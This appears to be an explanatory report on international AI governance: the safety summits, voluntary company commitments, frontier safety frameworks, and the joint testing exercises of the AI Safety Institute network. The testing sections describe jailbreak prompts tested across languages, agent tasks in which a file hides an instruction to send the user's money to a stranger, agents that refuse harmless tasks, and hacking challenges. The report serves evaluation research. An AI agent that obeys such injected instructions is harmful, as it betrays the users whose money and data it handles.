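The summits have been more successful at producing science. At Bletchley, all the attending countries welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group. Academics write the report, and a panel with representatives from the participating countries advises them.

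Advising on a text commits a government to less than approving it. A government that endorses a summit declaration takes responsibility for its wording, and will haggle over a sentence that could embarrass it. The Seoul ministers only had to "note" the interim edition, which they described as independent, so they could accept it as a common source of evidence without agreeing on how to respond to any of its findings.

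The interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. CSIS describes the original plan as a two-part report, which those editions completed. Ministers at Seoul had also resolved to support future reports, and a second full edition followed in 2026. It could draw on evidence that hardly existed at the time of the Bletchley summit, such as how well AI agents find flaws in real software.

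The report's effect on government policy is harder to show. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders said they would use assessments like it to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". But neither the Paris draft nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report. The Paris draft refers instead to a new United Nations panel for scientific advice. The report outlasted the political agenda that produced it and continued to describe severe risks after the governments' own texts had mostly stopped doing so.

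### Paris without the US and the UK

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixty governments signed the closing statement, as did the EU and the African Union, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. China signed this time, while the US and the UK did not.

The British government explained at once that it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance", and thought the statement avoided harder questions about national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

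Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the US. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision not to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

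The complaint about security has some basis in the statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces. A note in the statement limits it to civil uses of AI. But the same note describes this limit as the practice of earlier summits, and the UK had hosted one of those and co-hosted the other.

Washington gave no official reason. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, reports wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity was partly to blame. Vice-President JD Vance made the administration's general attitude clear when he told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. President Emmanuel Macron of France replied that AI needed rules to move forward, though he also wanted to cut red tape. Vance left before Macron's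 closing address, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### New Delhi and the declining share of safety

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Bletchley had drawn about 150 representatives, while the New Delhi meeting, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), attracted hundreds of thousands of participants.

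The US, the UK and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The official list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other published totals differ slightly. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) gave 86 countries on the day of publication, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, later gave 91 countries and organisations. The embassy's list includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, as well as all 28 countries at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye.

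The summits' names suggest that safety became less prominent. The first was the AI Safety Summit, the second was the AI Seoul Summit, and the next two had "action" and "impact" in their names. The table compares the texts and shows how often each uses the word "risk", including "risks" and "risk-based". The count for Paris comes from the draft of 7 February. The EU endorsed all five texts.

| Text | Countries | US | UK | China | Uses of "risk" |
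|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | 22 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

This is a crude measure, since the texts differ in length and a government can discuss danger in other words, but the wording suggests the same thing. At Bletchley, governments said it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". At New Delhi, they said it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects". The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "safe" or "safety". The Paris draft still used both, but its only mention of risk concerns the integrity of information.

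The New Delhi declaration replaces the focus on severe risks with seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and wider access to AI. The part closest to the Bletchley agenda is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. It could help a country without a testing institute. Like everything else in the declaration, the Commons is voluntary, and governments did not promise to contribute to it.

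Britain's signature is hard to reconcile with its objection to the Paris text, because the New Delhi declaration contains even less on global governance. The American signature is easier to understand, because the declaration supports "industry-led voluntary measures", respects national sovereignty and leaves out the Paris language on gender equality and linguistic diversity. Whether or not the Indian drafters had Washington in mind, the Trump administration could accept these terms.

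### The case for a broader agenda

RUSI's article presents the view of people who worked on AI safety and felt let down by the Paris summit. They had expected priorities to shift, but they had also expected governments to respect the process that Bletchley started. They object to the lost time as much as the lost wording, because governments had nine months to turn the Seoul promise into proposals but let the deadline pass and moved on to other topics.

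Other critics wanted the summits to confront different problems, and a return to the Bletchley agenda would not have been enough for them. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, says in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the meeting missed a chance to challenge large technology companies' belief that bigger is better.

The case for a broader agenda goes back to Bletchley, where participants asked governments to tackle existing harms, such as bias and false information, as energetically as frontier risks. They also pointed out that developing countries may have little access to what is needed to build AI but will still feel its effects. Most of the 87 countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate and no unreleased model to test. For their governments, affordable computing and trained staff are practical concerns, and a summit that ignored these would give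 them little reason to attend. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* welcomes a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI.

This is a good argument for adding subjects, but it doesn't explain why safety had to take up less of the agenda. The Seoul ministers discussed innovation and inclusivity at length and still wrote the most detailed passage on severe risks of any summit in the series. Kenya, Indonesia and Rwanda were among the countries that agreed to it. After the results of the UK institute's 2026 cyber tests, "theoretical" is also a poor description of the hazards.

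The number of signatories may be a better explanation. A host that wants the US, China and 85 other countries to sign has to remove whatever any of them strongly dislikes, and in 2025 and 2026 the American administration disliked talk of AI safety. Smaller groups could continue the technical work, as nine of the eleven Seoul parties did with Kenya through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. However, most of the countries exposed to the risks are not members of that network.

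### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants a joint declaration that governments can develop further a year later. His budget of six million francs is small compared with those of earlier summits. He also wants as little regulation as possible and would let companies set many of the standards.

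The government's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that the government plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of government. It also reports that members of every group in the lower house of parliament have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek results that others can verify.

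One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, proposes that countries negotiate common rules for the most critical AI systems in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel. He also wants an independent Swiss laboratory whose findings other countries would accept. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, a monthly column by politicians and others engaged in digital policy, he writes that after some hesitation the government is now asking parliament to pass the group's motion. As one of its sponsors, he has reason to be optimistic. The motion could change what Switzerland puts in the first draft, but any government that objects to a passage on extreme risks can still ask to have it removed or decline to sign.

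## Voluntary codes for companies: the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

In 2023 and 2024, governments that could not agree on common laws asked companies for promises instead. A government can keep a passage it dislikes out of a summit declaration, but it has far less control over what a company promises about its own models.

The EU and the UK did not agree on whether to legislate. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the EU had nearly finished its AI Act. Donelan told the Financial Times in Seoul that the UK still thought it too early to consider an AI safety law. She said the voluntary agreements from Bletchley had been working, according to a copy of the newspaper's report on Gamestartup (2024).

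Voluntary promises avoided this disagreement. Companies could make them without waiting for legislation and apply them to their models everywhere, which mattered to the many countries with no frontier developer of their own. The US had already secured such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

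### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the EU also takes part. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, publish their risk policies, protect model weights from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The remaining actions concern safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical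 standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

The code covers risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias and disinformation. G7 leaders told developers not to build or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but they set no threshold for "substantial". Two developers could therefore test the same model, reach opposite decisions about releasing it, and both claim to follow the code.

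The leaders presented the code as temporary, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They also accepted that countries might carry out the actions in different ways. The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw the wider Hiroshima package as a promising sign of international alignment, but G7 members could agree on the code because it did not require them to change their plans for domestic law.

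In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for other countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. The group had 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that takes part in the process. Joining is voluntary and does not require a country to regulate anyone.

### Reports to the OECD

The code included a promise to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed it. In March 2024 G7 ministers gave this job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD ran a pilot that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries and opened the full scheme on 7 February 2025.

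An organisation that takes part answers questions about how it manages risk, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. The OECD states in its disclaimer that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of November 2026 the OECD list had 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both 2025 and 2026. Most of the organisations are not frontier developers. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese organisation.

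The OECD relaunched the scheme in May 2026 with a simpler form, partly to attract smaller businesses. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among them, but neither had a 2026 report on the list six months later.

Filling in the form may still be worthwhile. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, concluded that the first round had been useful to companies internally and externally. A completed form also gives outsiders a statement they can later compare with the company's conduct. However, readers cannot tell from the OECD's list which reports are accurate.

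### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The Seoul commitments were narrower and more demanding than the Hiroshima code. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, nine of them American, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign, although the organisers had approached others before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

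Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models. The table shows which companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An asterisk marks companies that joined in February 2025.

| Country | Had published a framework for severe risks | Had not |
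|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic\*, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia\*, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | 01.AI\*, MiniMax\*, Zhipu AI |

IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories had published such a framework, so their signatures did little to widen the agreement's reach in practice.

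*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, has eight numbered clauses under three promised outcomes. Companies will manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it with outsiders. To be accountable, they agree to assign staff and resources to the work. To be open, they agree to publish how they carry out the commitments, though they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They should still share these details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

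The clauses on risk management are the most specific. Each company commits to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose those thresholds, and monitor how close its models are to reaching them. It also commits to explain which safeguards it will use and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

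The thresholds should be consistent with any relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined, though governments never agreed on the shared thresholds they had planned at Seoul. The companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they announced the changes publicly and gave reasons.

### How OpenAI handles a dangerous model

Clause IV, on what happens when a threshold is reached, is the most important test of a framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is among the strongest of those quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the research group SaferAI.

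OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It describes two levels of capability, High and Critical, that could lead to such harm. One threshold covers models that speed up AI research. To reach it, a model must produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of 20), and sustain that pace for several months.

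OpenAI's staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leaders then decide what to do, and they can act without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. For models at the Critical level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" if its safeguards are not good enough.

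This covers much of clause IV but leaves important decisions open. The framework does not address withdrawing a model already in use. It lists "potential safeguards" for High models without committing OpenAI to any of them, and it does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is unacceptable. It also lets OpenAI judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Even someone who knew all the test results might therefore be unable to predict whether OpenAI would stop.

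### Who met the deadline

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By September 2024, only four companies had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and one of these, Magic, had not yet signed the commitments.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept their promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. In mid-March METR still listed seven signatories without a framework, including Nvidia. Nvidia published one later that month, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. The total was still twelve in December.

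The deadline had some effect, since the number of frameworks tripled in about six months. But the companies that missed it faced no penalty, and most of them had still published nothing ten months later.

### What the frameworks left out

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher scored the framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Anthropic had the highest weighted total at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

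The reviewers judged only what companies had promised in writing, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. They also deliberately set a demanding standard for a young industry. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so that ranking warrants some caution. However, the reviewers also calculated that a company copying the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without devising new measures.

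Vague thresholds were a serious weakness. Many companies said they would act if a model gave "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, but did not define "meaningful". No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None had a clear process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and seven did not mention internal audits.

The promises to stop were weak too. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest on this criterion, with 50% each, while the other eight companies mostly scored 25% or less. Despite its score, xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

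xAI's conduct also shows how little a written threshold can matter. Its draft framework had specific limits on capability. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, despite having promised to share its evaluation results.

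*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on how well they fulfilled their 2023 commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes technical guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped its members. But companies that already cared more about safety may also have been more likely to join.

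### The retreat from pause pledges in 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2, from May 2025, committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not protect them adequately. Version 3.0, which replaced it in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

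Anthropic had already made a similar argument in version 2.2. If a competitor had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements. This is reasonable for one company considering a pause alone. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risks against competitors'. If every leading developer follows this rule, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them.

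Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks stay above the threshold. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a clear breach is hard to show. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years.

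In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, published grades that seven outside reviewers had given nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

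The institute chose several reviewers who share its worries about advanced AI, which may have affected the grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on their opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That is a fair objection to the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no framework by December 2025.

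On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. Outside auditors could fill one of the gaps that SaferAI found, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

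### From promises to law

Supporters of the Seoul commitments expected legislation to follow. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". In the same release, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. However, such promises could also make a law seem less urgent, and Donelan's remarks in Seoul lend this view some support.

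The EU and California provide the best evidence for Hendrycks's view. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. Companies had invented this kind of document, and more had adopted it through the Seoul commitments. Because leading developers already produced these frameworks, the industry had a harder time calling a legal requirement for them impractical.

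American federal policy fits the sceptics' view better. The White House collected voluntary commitments in 2023 and was still collecting them in 2026. CAIDP welcomed the Hiroshima code but urged G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn its principles into enforceable law. Voluntary promises seem to make it easier for governments that already want a law to write one, but they don't persuade reluctant governments to pass one.

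Where promises do become law, their wording still matters. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote that it "may consider" stopping training at a threshold would be much harder to fine than one that wrote that it "will" stop. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less. The EU's code reduces this problem because it includes criteria that the companies did not choose.

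Anthropic has since published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its voluntary scaling policy. Stelling and colleagues compared the framework with version 2.2 of the policy and found the policy more comprehensive.

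## The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could each set their own danger thresholds. A government that wanted to check a company's claims needed its own testers, and to compare findings with other governments, it needed tests that gave the same results in different countries. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU brought their AI safety institutes and similar offices together as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to work on such testing.

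### From pairs to a group

The US–UK memorandum of April 2024 was one of several deals between institutes. The UK institute had already agreed in February to work with Inria, France's national institute for computer science. On 20 May the UK and Canada announced a more practical partnership. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists staff secondments, shared priority access to Britain's new computing facilities, and joint research on "systemic AI safety", which studies how whole sectors and institutions cope with AI. In November 2024 Singapore made arrangements with both the UK institute and the EU AI Office.

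These dates suggest that the two-country deals and the Network developed at the same time. The Canadian deal came one day before the Seoul Statement of Intent, and the two governments already described it as part of a "growing network of Institutes". Singapore made its deals in the month the Network was launching. Governments probably wanted both kinds of arrangement because two countries can easily lend each other staff and computing time, but it takes a larger group to find out whether a test works in many countries and languages.

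### Ten members, with Kenya and without China

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the Statement of Intent the Network's founding document. Germany and Italy had signed it and were potential members, but in September 2024 Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy are therefore represented only through the EU, while France is also a member in its own right.

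China had not signed the Statement of Intent and had no clear equivalent of a safety institute. The US invited scientists from governments outside the Network to the first meeting, but its other plans made Chinese membership unlikely. On the day of the launch, it also announced a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks. The taskforce's stated aims included stopping adversaries from misusing American technology.

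### What the members agreed in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, as NIST (2024) had announced. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. They wanted a common technical understanding of AI risks that would help countries adopt "interoperable principles and best practices", a more modest aim than common laws. They planned to work together on research, testing models, interpreting the results, and including more countries and sharing information with them. The US institute became the first chair.

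Governments and private donors also promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video that AI generates. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* itemises the money:

- $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, for the 2025 financial year
- $3 million from the Knight Foundation
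- $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea
- about $1.4 million a year from Australia
- $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support
- $250,000 from the Omidyar Network

The total is just over $11 million if it includes one year of the Korean money, and above $16 million if it includes all four. The governments planned to spend their shares through their own agencies, so the Network did not gain a shared budget. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, which leaves the fate of the American share uncertain.

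The research was to cover fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Every member could agree to oppose these harms, but they are not the severe risks for which ministers at the Seoul summit had promised thresholds.

In a joint statement on risk assessment, the members agreed that assessments of advanced AI systems should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They did not set a limit on acceptable risk, so an assessor could meet all six requirements and still not know how much risk is too much. They asked the experts in San Francisco for advice on putting the list into practice. Three of the institutes had just tried out reproducibility, the easiest of the six to test.

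### The pilot test

In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Technical staff from the three institutes met every week and wrote down each choice they made. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions:

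- GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems at primary-school level.
- SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. A model that answers these anyway is making something up.
- MMMLU has exam-style questions in fourteen languages.

The institutes knew that the first two tests were probably saturated, meaning that the best models all scored too high for the results to distinguish them. They accepted this because they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together, and a new finding about Llama would have been a bonus. An easy test even helps with this, because a surprisingly low score from a strong model gives the testers good reason to suspect their own set-up.

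| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Set-up for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight solved problems before asking its question and told it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The three teams exchanged their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how each team's code extracted the final number. If the limit cuts the model off before it finishes, or the code doesn't recognise the form of the answer, the model gets no credit for correct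 arithmetic. After the teams fixed these faults, the American and Singaporean scores differed by 0.2 points.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because the institutes had deliberately tried different prompts. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the words in the model's answer that are also in the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the words in the correct answer that the model gave. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the correct answer is "King Harold Godwinson" and the model replies "Harold", precision is 1, recall is one third and F1 is 0.5.

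The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and also spent more time refining its instructions. Its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. Because it made both changes at once, the scores don't show how much each helped. Each of the three scores is a valid measure of how the model performs under particular instructions. But the gap is almost as large as the ten-point lead that the US institute reported for OpenAI's o1 over older models on its cyber challenges. If two institutes test two models with different prompts, they could easily conclude that one model is better when it only had a better prompt.

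Only the US institute ran MMMLU, and the three institutes published no scores for it. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American testers had given the model worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. Members later concluded that native speakers should help prepare such tests.

### Ten languages

Singapore followed this advice in the second exercise. It published the first results with Japan on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025). The members wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether an AI model can reliably mark the answers.

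*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes began with 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They translated all or part of the set into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and staff from the institutes both assessed whether each response was acceptable, and the human assessment counted where it differed from the model's.

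On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The published results do not identify which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and scores were lowest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

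The judge model disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common error was to accept responses that gave a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this response, but the human marker rejected it.

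Canadian staff, who handled Cantonese, found that one prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Better translation could not solve this problem, because institutes that agree on how to run a test can still disagree about which answers should fail. The British and American institutes had met a similar problem when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards.

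Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested only two models, had few markers for most languages, and based the results on a single run in each language. The US is not among the nine participants they name, though it may have joined a separate cybersecurity strand of the exercise.

### Agents

In its third exercise, the Network tested models working as agents. It published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cyberattacks.

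*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the first strand. Some were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but carelessly worded. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password, and it was supposed to leave that one out or ask the user what to do. All the tools were simulated, so no money or data was actually sent.

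The agents did badly. In English they passed about 40% of the tasks, and the best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. But an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, where a task was carelessly worded, by being unable to use the tools, so the pass rate does not distinguish dangerous agents from useless ones. The two judge models were little help in telling them apart, since they disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time.

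In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on hacking challenges, including the Cybench set from the US–UK tests, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in an attempt produced almost no extra successes. Making the agents' choices more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's, so a single standard setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents had failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the agents' scores.

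### Who runs the tests

Some members have done much more of the testing than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise.

Kenya's role did grow. In the language exercise, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili responses. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position contributes to a test but can't repeat it or decide what it should measure. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

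There is a practical case for the existing arrangement, since one of the Network's original aims was to avoid duplicating work, and ten institutes each running every test would duplicate a lot of it. Singapore also published the language prompts, so other institutes can rerun them if they have the computers. Canada is a rich country and its role was much like Kenya's, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain the countries' roles. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role.

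Their strongest evidence is that automated marking in the agent exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and Kenya, whose staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, had little control over the marking instruments. This does not prove that the division of labour caused the errors, but it does show a drawback of leaving the design of a test to people who don't speak the language.

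At the Network's launch, *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024), from the Washington think tank New America, called for discussions among many disciplines alongside the work of the technical institutes. The Network has invited industry and civil society to its meetings, but the institutes design the tests.

### No right to a model

Membership does not entitle an institute to access a developer's models. The first two exercises avoided this problem by using open-weight models, and the third used a mixture of open and closed ones. The institutes could therefore practise their methods without asking for the early access that Anthropic and OpenAI had given the UK and US, but testing a model after it is published is too late to affect its release.

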